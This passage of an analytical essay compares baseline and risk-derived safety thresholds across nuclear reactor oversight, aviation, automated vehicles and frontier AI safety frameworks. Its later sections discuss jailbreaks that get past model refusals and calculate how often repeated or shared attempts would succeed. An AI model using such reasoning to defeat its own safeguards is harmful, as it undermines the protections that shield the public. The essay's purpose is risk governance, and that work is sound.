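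The Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority cites practical drift, the gradual loosening of daily practice, as a reason for monitoring. Thresholds that rise with the drift are poorly suited to detecting it. The authority partly makes up for this by also suggesting a target, such as a 5 percent improvement in the mean each year. The airline in the example would miss that target seven times in a row, which should worry its managers even without an alert.

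It makes sense to update a baseline when routes, aircraft and reporting habits change, because the old average may no longer describe normal operation. One compromise is to update it less readily. The *ICAO Methodology for Accident Rate Calculation and Trending* uses a five-year average as its baseline and changes it only if the accident rate has been outside a band around that average for two consecutive years. People would then notice a slow rise when it left the band, before the baseline moved.

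The baseline would still move up afterwards. A better rule for a safety threshold is probably to lower it automatically when performance improves but raise it only for a stated reason, such as a change in how staff report incidents.

### Two methods on one scale

The NRC rates American reactors on performance indicators, each with up to four coloured bands. Its *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains where each threshold comes from. The best example is the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, about a year at 80 percent of capacity.

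| Band | Unplanned shutdowns | Basis for the start of the band | Regulator's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 or fewer | | Normal inspections |
| White | More than 3 | Beyond the range of about 95 percent of plants | Possibly closer oversight |
| Yellow | More than 6 | Core damage frequency up by 10⁻⁵ a year | Specific action by the NRC |
| Red | More than 25 | Core damage frequency up by 10⁻⁴ a year | Treats the loss of safety margin as unacceptable |

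Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per year that overheat and damage the reactor's fuel. An increase of 10⁻⁵ means one more expected accident per 100,000 years of operation.

The white threshold is a baseline drawn from plants' past performance. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, supplied the highest value each plant had recorded for each indicator. The NRC then chose a round number that about 95 percent of plants had never exceeded. Because the calculation used each plant's worst value, far fewer than 5 percent of plants would normally be above the threshold at any one time.

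The NRC considered setting the threshold at the mean plus two standard deviations but feared that the worst plants would make it too lenient. Suppose, hypothetically, that 19 plants each have 2 shutdowns a year and one has 12. The mean plus two standard deviations is 6.9. If the worst plant deteriorates to 22 shutdowns, the threshold rises to 11.7 for every plant, although the others have not changed. A threshold chosen to include 95 percent of plants is 2 in both cases.

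For the yellow and red thresholds, the NRC varied the number of shutdowns in risk models to find the values at which core damage frequency rose by the chosen amounts. It used seven of its own simplified models and six built by plant owners, and the Nuclear Energy Institute provided results from another twelve. The reasoning is the same as for the shuttle operator's limit value, except that the NRC limited the increase in risk rather than the total.

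American regulations do not define unacceptable risk numerically, so the NRC had to justify its choice of 10⁻⁵. It took the figure from its rules for modifying plants, under which it does not accept a permanent change that raises core damage frequency by more than 10⁻⁵ a year. It argued that uncorrected poor performance is in effect a permanent change. For the red threshold it chose an increase ten times as large, and it states that even a plant in the red band would have some margin before the public was in undue danger.

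The NRC also checked the white threshold against the risk models. If plants in the sample had performed exactly at that threshold, their core damage frequency would have risen by less than 10⁻⁵. The threshold was therefore strict enough, although nobody had derived it from risk.

Using both thresholds also helps with chance variation. If shutdowns follow a Poisson distribution, a plant with a true rate of 1 per 7,000 hours will leave the green band in about 2 percent of years. A plant with a true rate of 6 per 7,000 hours will reach the yellow band in only 39 percent of years, but the white band or worse in 85 percent. The NRC deliberately did not raise the yellow threshold to allow for chance, because crossing it is a sign of poor performance and not in itself grounds for penalties.

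The scheme allows the whole increase of 10⁻⁵ for each indicator separately, so a plant with several indicators just below their yellow thresholds could have several times that much added risk. The NRC partly deals with this weakness by responding more strongly when a plant has more than one indicator outside the green band.

### Indicators that the risk models could not help with

Large changes in some indicators barely affected the calculated core damage frequency, and other indicators had no direct connection to the models. The NRC had to set thresholds for both groups in other ways.

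| Indicator | White band begins | Yellow band begins | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned changes in reactor power | Above 6 per 7,000 hours | None | Industry mean plus one standard deviation |
| Failures that could disable a safety function | Above 5 or 6 a year, depending on reactor type | None | Industry mean plus one standard deviation |
| Radioactivity in the cooling water | Above 50% of the plant's legal limit | Above 100% | Existing regulation |
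| Correct decisions in emergency drills | Below 90% | Below 70% | Past success rate and expert judgement |
| Key emergency staff who took part in drills | Below 80% | Below 60% | Agreement among experts, without past data |

None of these indicators has a red band, and the NRC justifies this better for some than for others. A plant whose cooling water exceeds the legal limit must soon shut down anyway, so a red band would add little. For emergency drills, the NRC says that no risk calculation can show what success rate should force a plant to close, and that inspectors can better judge performance that poor. That may be true, but it leaves plants without a stated lower limit.

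The threshold for drills also shows how a baseline can look more scientific than it is. Between 1994 and 1997, plants made about 1,410 decisions in emergency exercises and got 51 wrong, a success rate of 96 percent. The NRC took the square root of the average success rate as the standard deviation, which gave 9.7 percentage points, and subtracted it from the average to get 87 percent. It then rounded this up to 90 percent.

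That formula does not measure normal variation, because its result depends on whether the success rate is written as 96 or 0.96. The NRC expected a typical plant to make about 120 such decisions in the two years that the indicator covers, which gives a binomial standard deviation of only 1.7 percentage points. A plant with an average success rate would therefore fall below 90 percent in fewer than one in a thousand two-year periods. The NRC concedes that its calculation lacked rigour. The 90 percent standard may still be sensible, but because experts agreed on it rather than because worse results are outside the usual range of chance.

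### The test on 17 plants

Before introducing the scheme, the NRC compared the indicators with its earlier opinions of 17 reactors. It had rated three reactors superior and four average. Four had shown declining performance, and six were on its watch list of plants with serious problems.

The indicators generally separated poor plants from superior ones but were less good at recognising average performance. Some plants had poor ratings because of design faults, for which no valid indicator existed. The NRC expected its inspectors to find such problems.

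Unplanned power changes and safety system failures were the indicators that agreed best with the NRC's earlier opinions, though neither has a risk-based threshold. The NRC regards both as early signs of trouble that may later appear in indicators more closely connected to risk. An indicator can therefore help identify badly run plants even if nobody can calculate how much danger it represents.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the test compared the indicators with the opinions of regulators, who probably already paid attention to power changes and failed safety systems when they rated the plants. Serious accidents are too rare for the test to have shown which indicators predict them.

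### Disagreements about the thresholds

The NRC's independent advisers disagreed about the white threshold. In the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Revised Reactor Oversight Process* (2000), some members argue that it is too high to give early warning. They say that nearly all indicators would always be green and so provide little information, and that plant operators might treat a green rating as proof of good performance and stop trying to improve.

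Other members defended the choice, arguing that the industry's overall performance was acceptable, so the existing range of values was too, and that a threshold at 95 percent would pick out the unusual plants. They admitted the figure was somewhat arbitrary but considered it good enough to start with.

Both views are reasonable because they concern different purposes. A threshold that nearly every plant has stayed within is good for deciding where to send extra inspectors, but it will not detect an excellent plant that is becoming mediocre. The defence also depends on the industry being safe enough. The NRC's check against the risk models gave some support for this, but an operator using only its own records would not have that support.

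A third group of advisers wanted each plant to have its own thresholds. Reactors differ in design, so the same number of failures can be harmless at one plant and serious at another. With a common threshold, a plant with other good safeguards could receive a white rating and come under pressure to improve a number that hardly affects its safety. The NRC's staff agreed that individual thresholds would be ideal but said they could not yet set them.

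However, these advisers proposed setting each plant's thresholds from its own past values. A plant with a poor history would then get lenient thresholds, and a plant with an excellent history would get strict ones, as in aviation. The differences in design are a good reason to give each plant its own risk model, but not to judge it by its own past.

The red threshold drew a different objection. In NRC's *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (1999), Commissioner Dicus pointed out that the staff themselves thought a reactor could not, in practice, reach 25 unplanned shutdowns in a year. That would mean a shutdown about every 12 days of operation. Dicus wanted every threshold for unacceptable performance to be meaningful on its own, even if other indicators would give earlier warning. Commissioner Merrifield similarly asked why a plant should need to have 20 "risk-significant"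 shutdowns in three years before the NRC considered its performance unacceptable.

The best defence of the threshold of 25 is that the risk models produced it. Shutdowns are fairly safe when the equipment that cools the reactor afterwards works, so it takes very many of them to raise the risk by 10⁻⁴. A threshold of 10 would look more useful but would misrepresent the danger. Dicus was nevertheless right that a threshold nobody can reach offers no protection. The NRC could have left out the red band for shutdowns and explained that other indicators would have to detect that much additional risk.

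Dicus also objected to indicators with no red band, because omitting the band could suggest that any performance, however bad, would be acceptable. She warned that thresholds suited to the industry in 1999 might not suit it ten years later.

### How the thresholds changed

The NRC changed several thresholds soon after proposing them. One indicator measured the percentage of time a plant's emergency power supply was unavailable. In March 1999 the NRC raised that indicator's white threshold from 2.5 to 3.8 percent to accommodate rules that let plants take this equipment out of service for two weeks. It also raised the thresholds for two cooling systems from 1.5 to 2 percent to match the industry's own goals for 2000. A year later, after looking at new historical data, it returned all of them to their original values.

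The shuttle operator's test for loosening a level would have rejected both increases, because longer maintenance periods and industry goals do not make an unavailable generator less dangerous. A baseline has no premises about harm that could settle whether an increase is justified, so it is easier to adjust for convenience than a derived threshold.

In March 2000 the NRC also used the new data to lower the threshold for power changes from 8 to 6 and to raise the one for safety system failures in one reactor type from 5 to 6. For radiation protection failures, it replaced a limit of 5 in three years with a limit of 2 in one year. As with the shuttles, these numbers can't be compared without their exposure, and the new limit is looser for some plants and stricter for others. A plant with a steady 2 failures a year would have breached the old limit but is within the new one. A plant with 3 failures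 in one year and none in the other two would have been within the old limit but breaches the new one.

In April 2006 the NRC replaced the indicators for unavailable equipment with the Mitigating System Performance Index. For each of five safety systems, such as emergency power, the index adds up the changes in core damage frequency that result from equipment being more or less available and reliable than industry baseline values. It covers the last three years, and its white, yellow and red bands begin at increases of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ a year.

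For these systems, even the white threshold is now based on risk. Past performance only sets the baseline from which the index measures changes. A pump failure counts for more at a plant that depends heavily on that pump, which largely addresses the concern of advisers who wanted individual thresholds. But every plant needs a suitable risk model, and mistakes in the model directly affect the plant's rating.

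The remaining baseline thresholds are still disputed. One of them allows a plant one complicated shutdown a year, meaning one in which operators also had to deal with problems such as a loss of cooling water supply. Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, proposes on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute that the NRC abolish this indicator, partly because its threshold only marks unusual plants and has no connection to calculated risk. Riti adds that another indicator already counts these shutdowns, that inspectors follow up all of them, and that four of the industry's eight formal questions about indicators since 2022 concerned this one.

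The lack of a risk-based threshold is the weakest of these arguments. When the NRC tested the indicator on past events, the indicator flagged every shutdown that the NRC had considered significant for risk, provided there was enough information to judge. The indicator may still be redundant if inspectors would have investigated all those events anyway.

Dicus's warning about ageing thresholds seems to have been justified. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports clear evidence that reactor performance has improved since the scheme began in 2000. As performance improves, a threshold based on the plants of the 1990s becomes less likely to detect a plant that is getting worse. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts 90 of the 95 reactors in the highest performance category for 2025 and the other five in the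 second, although these categories also depend on inspections.

In March 2026 the NRC voted for a leaner scheme that, together with related changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38 percent. The improved record is a fair reason to inspect less. But the NRC had relied on inspectors to find problems that its indicators miss, so the remaining thresholds now matter more.

### When a baseline is the better choice

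A baseline is better than a derived threshold when there is no usable risk model. The NRC had no way to calculate how dangerous an unplanned power change is, and an invented conversion factor would have given a false impression of precision. The baseline at least let the agency identify plants that deserved attention.

Setting thresholds from past performance is also better when the aim is to detect change. Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Manual Advisory (AMA) No. 571.101/1* describes the purpose of an alert level as finding significant deviations from a previously acceptable standard of performance. If an engine part that used to fail once a year starts failing every month, mechanics should find out why, even if the aircraft could safely tolerate the failures. The new fault may get worse or affect other parts.

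The two kinds of threshold respond to different information, as the shuttle example shows. At the predicted rate, monthly counts of missed detections have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so ICAO's method gives thresholds of 6, 8 and 10. The lowest and highest happen to match the warning and invalidation levels the operator derived from its risk budget.

The agreement depends on how far the fleet drives and how often the emergency stop could fail. If the fleet drove twice as far each month, chance variation would shrink and the baseline lines would fall to 5.4, 6.8 and 8.2, while the invalidation level would stay at 10. If new track tests showed that the emergency stop could fail twice as often as the operator had allowed for, the invalidation level would fall to 5, but the baseline lines would stay the same.

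The operator can check a baseline against its budget in the same way as the NRC:

1. Enter the baseline threshold into the risk model as if the system always performed at that level.
2. Compare the resulting risk with the budget, using the same cautious estimates as for the invalidation level.
3. If the risk is over budget, lower the threshold.
4. Repeat the check whenever the baseline or the risk model changes.

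On cautious estimates, the shuttles' current thresholds of 6, 8 and 10 would use 60, 80 and 100 percent of the pedestrian budget, so all three pass the budget check. If missed detections rose by 10 percent a year and the operator reset its thresholds annually, after seven years the mean would be 7.8 and the thresholds would be 10.6, 13.4 and 16.2. All three would fail the check, and the operator would have to keep its alert thresholds at or below 10 regardless of recent performance.

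This check needs at least a rough risk model. An operator without one can still keep the original baseline for comparison, so that a slow decline stays visible. The operator should describe a breach as a sign that something has changed, and should not claim that the absence of a breach means the system is safe.

An operator with a good model can use both kinds of threshold. The shuttle engineers could use a baseline threshold of 8 to identify unusual months and the derived threshold to check whether the safety case still holds.

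### What monitoring rules ask of automated vehicles

Regulators of automated vehicles are only starting to face these choices. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022), written for the UK's Department for Transport, sets out a scheme for monitoring vehicles after approval. Manufacturers and operators would collect the data, and a regulator would develop the thresholds and compare each vehicle's performance with human driving and with the vehicle's own record. One purpose is to check whether vehicles perform as claimed in the safety cases submitted for their approval.

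The proposal includes both lagging and leading indicators because crashes are too rare to be enough on their own. British urban roads have about 4.84 deaths per billion vehicle miles. Perren and colleagues calculate that automated vehicles would need to drive 612 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are at least as safe. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 20 mph would take almost 35 years to cover that distance. The regulator should still count crashes, because a vehicle much more dangerous than a human driver would be detected sooner.

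The leading indicators include hard braking, near misses, broken traffic rules and cases where the automated system hands over control. They provide far more data, but nobody yet knows how closely they relate to injuries. Perren and colleagues believe this will become clear only after vehicles are in use. Until then, a regulator cannot reliably convert an injury target into a permitted number of near misses.

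Comparison with human drivers has a similar problem. Collision databases record crashes but not how often ordinary drivers brake hard or come too close to a cyclist. The report suggests collecting such data from instrumented cars driven by people in comparable conditions. Even then, some indicators, such as those that track when an automated system hands over control, have no human equivalent.

Thresholds for leading indicators will therefore probably have to start as baselines. Perren and colleagues expect baselines to be easier to set for a slow vehicle in a single known area, because its normal behaviour varies less and anything unusual is easier to recognise. They also want to sort the data by conditions that affect risk.

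The law does not set these thresholds. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles in Britain to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the UN regulations require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service, but neither prescribes fixed metrics. A manufacturer could therefore report how its near misses compare with last year's average without knowing how many its safety case allows.

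The manufacturer could prepare for a derived threshold by recording, from the first day of service, what happened after each near miss. If 4 of 2,000 near misses were followed by collisions, for example, it would initially estimate that 1 near miss in 500 leads to a collision. With so few collisions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,800. The manufacturer could calculate a provisional limit from the cautious end of that range, about 1 in 200, and revise it as the fleet gained experience.

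## How thresholds are set for advanced AI models

Developers of the most advanced AI models mainly want to prevent harms that have never happened, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make. They therefore have no accident record from which to calculate a threshold, unlike manufacturers of automated vehicles, who can learn from collisions.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviews the safety frameworks that twelve AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. These frameworks describe which dangerous abilities the companies test their models for and which safeguards they add when a model has them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI base some of their thresholds on past progress and set the rest by judgement, rather than deriving any from a stated risk target.

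### Thresholds on what a model can do

An AI developer tests a model before release and sets thresholds on its abilities, whereas a shuttle operator counts events on the road. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold for "meaningful" help to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021.

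Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains how the company sets such a threshold. Its staff identify the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then define a "critical capability level" as the smallest set of abilities a model would need for this to happen. Like a bow-tie diagram, this connects the metric to the harm. But the framework gives no probabilities for these paths, so nobody can calculate how much risk a model exactly at the level would add.

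OpenAI makes its capability thresholds easier to measure with "indicative thresholds", which are test scores chosen in advance. A score above an indicative threshold suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold, but is not conclusive. An internal group of senior staff weighs the scores with other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

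Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In its recommendations for the industry, it instead asks developers for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy tied each capability level to safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place.

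Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. That may be right, but outsiders who learn that a model has crossed a threshold can now predict less about what Anthropic will do.

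### Baselines for the speed of AI research

All three companies also watch for models that greatly accelerate AI research, because new dangers might then appear faster than anyone could prepare. They use baselines to set thresholds for this acceleration.

| Developer | Threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the rate of progress | The expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI |
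| OpenAI | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time, for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Google | Progress "substantially accelerating" | Historical rates |

Anthropic uses "double the rate" to mean two years' progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

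These baselines avoid the main weakness of aviation's yearly reset. OpenAI's baseline stays at 2024, and Anthropic's historical comparison excludes periods when AI contributed significantly to the research. A gradual acceleration therefore cannot raise the baseline the company compares it with.

The multiples are harder to justify, because neither company calculates its multiple from the harm that faster progress might cause. A company whose rate of progress had tripled would be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's. The two thresholds are not fully comparable, since OpenAI also has a lower one for models that help its researchers as much as a good engineering assistant would.

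A developer could derive a multiple from how quickly it can update its safeguards. OpenAI's example of a fivefold acceleration is a new generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If, for illustration, a developer needed eight weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards for each generation, it would fall behind once progress was more than 2.5 times as fast as in 2024. This calculation still contains no risk target, but others can check the reasoning behind the number.

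### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

Google tests its models at intervals, so a model could pass a critical capability level between two tests. To prevent this, Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly before each critical level. The distance between the two is the safety buffer, which has the same purpose as the gap between the shuttles' warning and invalidation levels.

Suppose a critical level corresponds to a test score of 80, scores could rise 3 points a month, and the next assessment and the work on safeguards would together take five months. The shuttle operator's formula would then put the alert threshold at 65. Google says it may test more often or move the threshold if progress becomes too fast for the buffer, but its framework gives neither the size of the buffer nor the rate of progress it assumes.

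Google may change an alert threshold that a model has reached if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable. This can be legitimate, for example if the test turned out to measure the wrong ability. But it also loosens a threshold after a breach, so Google should have to identify a changed premise, as the shuttle operator must.

To allow for uncertainty, OpenAI has instead treated a model as having crossed a threshold when its staff could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also regards every test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later get more out of it with better tools and techniques.

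OpenAI applied this margin to a model called Astra. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. A model can meet that threshold by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and developing working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Twenty-five days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that the model had reached the threshold.

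In this case the margin worked, since the precautions began before the evidence was complete. But the decision still depended on judgement. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its ability. Experts also saw it break into a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system, and somebody had to decide whether this amounted to "many" critical systems.

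OpenAI's margin also covers only uncertainty about what the model can do, not the possibility that attackers will learn to get around safeguards.

### Acceptable risk without a number

European rules require developers to explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. OpenAI's public summary for the code is its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

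OpenAI's summary defines the risks it covers partly by the size of the harm, including any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher bar of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A limit derived for one definition would therefore be wrong for the other.

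Neither document specifies how often such an incident may happen. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, and it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". But it does not publish the probability it would accept. A shuttle claim would have the same gap if it defined a serious injury but omitted the 10 million km.

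The margins have no stated size either. OpenAI says they should be "appropriate" and gives its treatment of uncertain capability thresholds as an example. Google lists more of what a margin would need to cover, including improvements in a model's abilities after the assessment and the chance that someone disables or bypasses its safeguards. An engineer using the setpoint method would then estimate each of these and combine them.

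In its summary, OpenAI commits to recording why it accepts a risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It could turn each condition into a safety indicator. For example, if the justification assumed that few people could get past the safeguards, OpenAI could set a threshold for that number and count the people who do.

The companies also compare their models with those of competitors. Google considers whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already available, because its own model may then add little risk. This comparison is sensible for one release, but it lets the acceptable level of risk rise as other developers become less careful. If ten developers each added 0.01 serious incidents a year, each could call its own contribution small, even though the total would be 0.1.

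OpenAI and Anthropic put some limits on this argument. After a competitor releases a dangerous model, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than that competitor. Anthropic promises to report the absolute risk from its models, and its board must approve decisions that depend heavily on comparisons with other developers. Stelling and colleagues still warn that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry.

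A review of twelve companies scored all of them below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The review predates the 2026 frameworks. Its criteria come from a proposal by some of the reviewers, so a low score partly shows that a company follows a different approach. Even so, the newer frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI lack a numerical risk target.

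### Pairing risk and control indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and nuclear power. It begins with a risk tolerance, the equivalent of a risk target. Ideally this is a probability multiplied by a severity, but Campos and colleagues also accept a probability for an event described in words. Their example is a chance of no more than 10 percent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

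The developer then chooses two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator measures something that makes harm more likely, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skills. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by the share of harmful requests they stop. Each risk threshold has a matching control threshold, so a more dangerous model must have better safeguards.

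Fixing any two of the three values, the tolerance and the two thresholds, determines the third. Missed detections and failures of the emergency stop were related in a similar way for the shuttles. Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist for the worst AI risks, so developers often have to take the safeguards as given and limit the model's abilities instead.

The developer connects the indicators to harm by breaking a scenario into steps and estimating the probability of each. Where data is missing, experts can supply estimates through a structured survey. They might judge which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group became 10 percentage points more likely to get malicious software into a large American company. Developers can do most of this work before they finish training a model, which leaves mainly the testing for the end.

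Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as the FAA does for aircraft. Until then, they want developers to state their own tolerance and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

### A budget for misuse

In an invented example, a developer sets a risk budget of 0.01 serious events a year, or one a century, from people misusing its model for one kind of attack. It estimates that 200 people a year seek harmful help from the model and that 1 in 1,000 of those who get it would cause such an event. Without safeguards, all 200 would get help, leading to 0.2 events a year, 20 times the budget.

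If the safeguards fail for a share f of these people, the limit value of f follows from

200 × f × 0.001 = 0.01, so f = 0.05.

The safeguards may therefore fail for at most 5 percent of the people who seek harmful help, or 10 people a year.

The 1-in-1,000 figure depends partly on what the model can do, since a more capable model would help more of these people succeed. The table shows how the limit changes with this figure.

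| People who cause the event after getting help | Safeguards may fail for | People a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 100% | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10 |
| 1 in 400 | 2% | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 1 |

The first row gives the capability threshold at which the developer needs safeguards. The fourth row gives the most capable model the developer can release if its best safeguards fail for 2 percent of people. The developer would still need a test whose scores track these probabilities, and finding one is probably the hardest part of the method.

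As with the shuttles, the unit matters, because the limit is 5 percent of people and a determined person will try more than once. If everyone made ten independent attempts, the safeguards could fail in only about 0.5 percent of them without exceeding the limit.

This makes published refusal rates hard to interpret. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. If real attempts were independent and succeeded as often as test attempts, almost three in five people would get past Astra's refusals within ten tries.

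That is not an estimate of Astra's actual risk, because OpenAI also uses separate systems to detect misuse and restricts access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. But a refusal rate cannot show whether a model is within its risk budget until someone has worked out how often people attempt misuse and what the other safeguards catch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the company's announcement compares Astra with the earlier model and gives no minimum refusal rate.

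Attempts are also unlikely to be independent, because people share jailbreaks. If someone published one that worked for everybody, about 17 people would get harmful help in a month, well over the limit for the whole year. To stay within that limit, the developer would have to block the jailbreak within 18 days, even with no other failures that year. The budget therefore also sets a maximum response time, which the developer can rehearse meeting.

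### When one factor could be ten times higher

Nobody knows the 1-in-1,000 figure precisely. If the true figure could be 1 in 100, a cautious developer would use that value. Its safeguards could then fail for at most 0.5 percent of people, or 1 person a year.

The developer cannot test such a strict limit by counting failures in actual use. If the safeguards failed for 20 people a year, twice the original limit of 10, the developer would have only a 1 percent chance of recording 10 or fewer. If they failed for 2 people a year, twice the strict limit, it would have a 41 percent chance of recording no more than 1. By the rule of three, the developer would need three years without any failure to be 95 percent confident of meeting the strict limit, and by then it would probably have replaced the model. This calculation also assumes that the developer notices every failure, but people who get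 harmful help have good reason to hide it.

The developer could instead pay skilled testers to attack the safeguards. If 60 testers all failed, the developer could be 95 percent confident that no more than 5 percent of such people would get past the safeguards. To lower that limit to 0.5 percent, about 600 testers would all have to fail. The testers would have to work independently and be as capable and persistent as real attackers, so this test would be expensive and still leave some doubt.

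The method of combining expert estimates also affects the limit. Suppose half the experts favour 1 in 1,000 and half favour 1 in 100, and the developer trusts both groups equally. The ordinary average is 0.0055, which gives a limit of 0.9 percent, or about 2 people a year. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 1 in 316, would give 1.6 percent, or about 3 people a year. The ordinary average is the right choice for a budget of expected events because the higher estimate contributes far more of them, though it is still less cautious than using 1 in 100.

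### Whether such numbers can carry a threshold

Some developers would say this range of limits is a reason not to derive thresholds at all. Experts can only guess one factor to within a power of ten, which is enough to move the limit from 10 people to 1. There may be no past event to check the result against, and a precise-looking figure could persuade managers to release a model they would otherwise have held back.

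AI models also change more than most engineered systems. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, that they often have no certified system to compare it with, and that its behaviour may change with new prompts or tools. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, partly because each new level of ability brings unpredictable complexity.

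Campos and colleagues reply that developers who state no tolerance still have one, because their choice of safeguards determines how much risk they accept. The misuse example shows this if we start from the failure rate. A developer that simply decides a 5 percent failure rate is good enough accepts one event a century if 1 in 1,000 people who get help cause the event, but one a decade if 1 in 100 do. The uncertainty is the same as before, but nobody outside the company can see it. Stelling and colleagues add that a stated tolerance makes it easier to notice when a company weakens its standards.

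This reply seems right about the assumptions, but it does not show that a derived number alone should decide a release. The calculation is most useful for showing when the disagreement matters. With the budget and the 200 people fixed, the example gives three ranges.

| Share of people for whom the safeguards fail | If 1 in 1,000 cause the event | If 1 in 100 cause the event |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Within budget | Within budget |
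| 0.5% to 5% | Within budget | Over budget |
| Above 5% | Over budget | Over budget |

Experts who disagree about the last factor can still agree that an 8 percent failure rate is too high and that 0.3 percent is low enough. Between 0.5 and 5 percent, the developer has to use judgement or look for better evidence. If it releases the model, it should record which value it relied on, so that others can challenge that value and it can be corrected after an incident. The other two estimates need the same check, since twice as many people seeking help would halve both limits.

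Lee and colleagues include threshold-based decisions among their four reusable patterns for AI safety cases. They also build on proposals for dynamic safety cases and want to connect claims to live measurements. For the misuse example, this would mean recalculating the limit when the number of people seeking help changed or a new model became more useful to them. More frequent updates would not help much with the factor experts disagree about most, because serious events are too rare to provide data on it.

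Companies also have a legal reason to avoid publishing numbers. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine large AI developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. It is easier to prove that a company exceeded a 5 percent limit than that its safeguards were not "sufficient", so a developer that published a strict limit could face more legal risk than one that promised only to act appropriately. This strengthens the case for letting regulators set the risk target, since every developer would then have to meet the same one.

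OpenAI could state more of its assumptions without waiting for a regulator. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026. The new version could state how often OpenAI would tolerate a severe incident and give a range for each factor in its risk estimates, even if the company still made the final decision by judgement.
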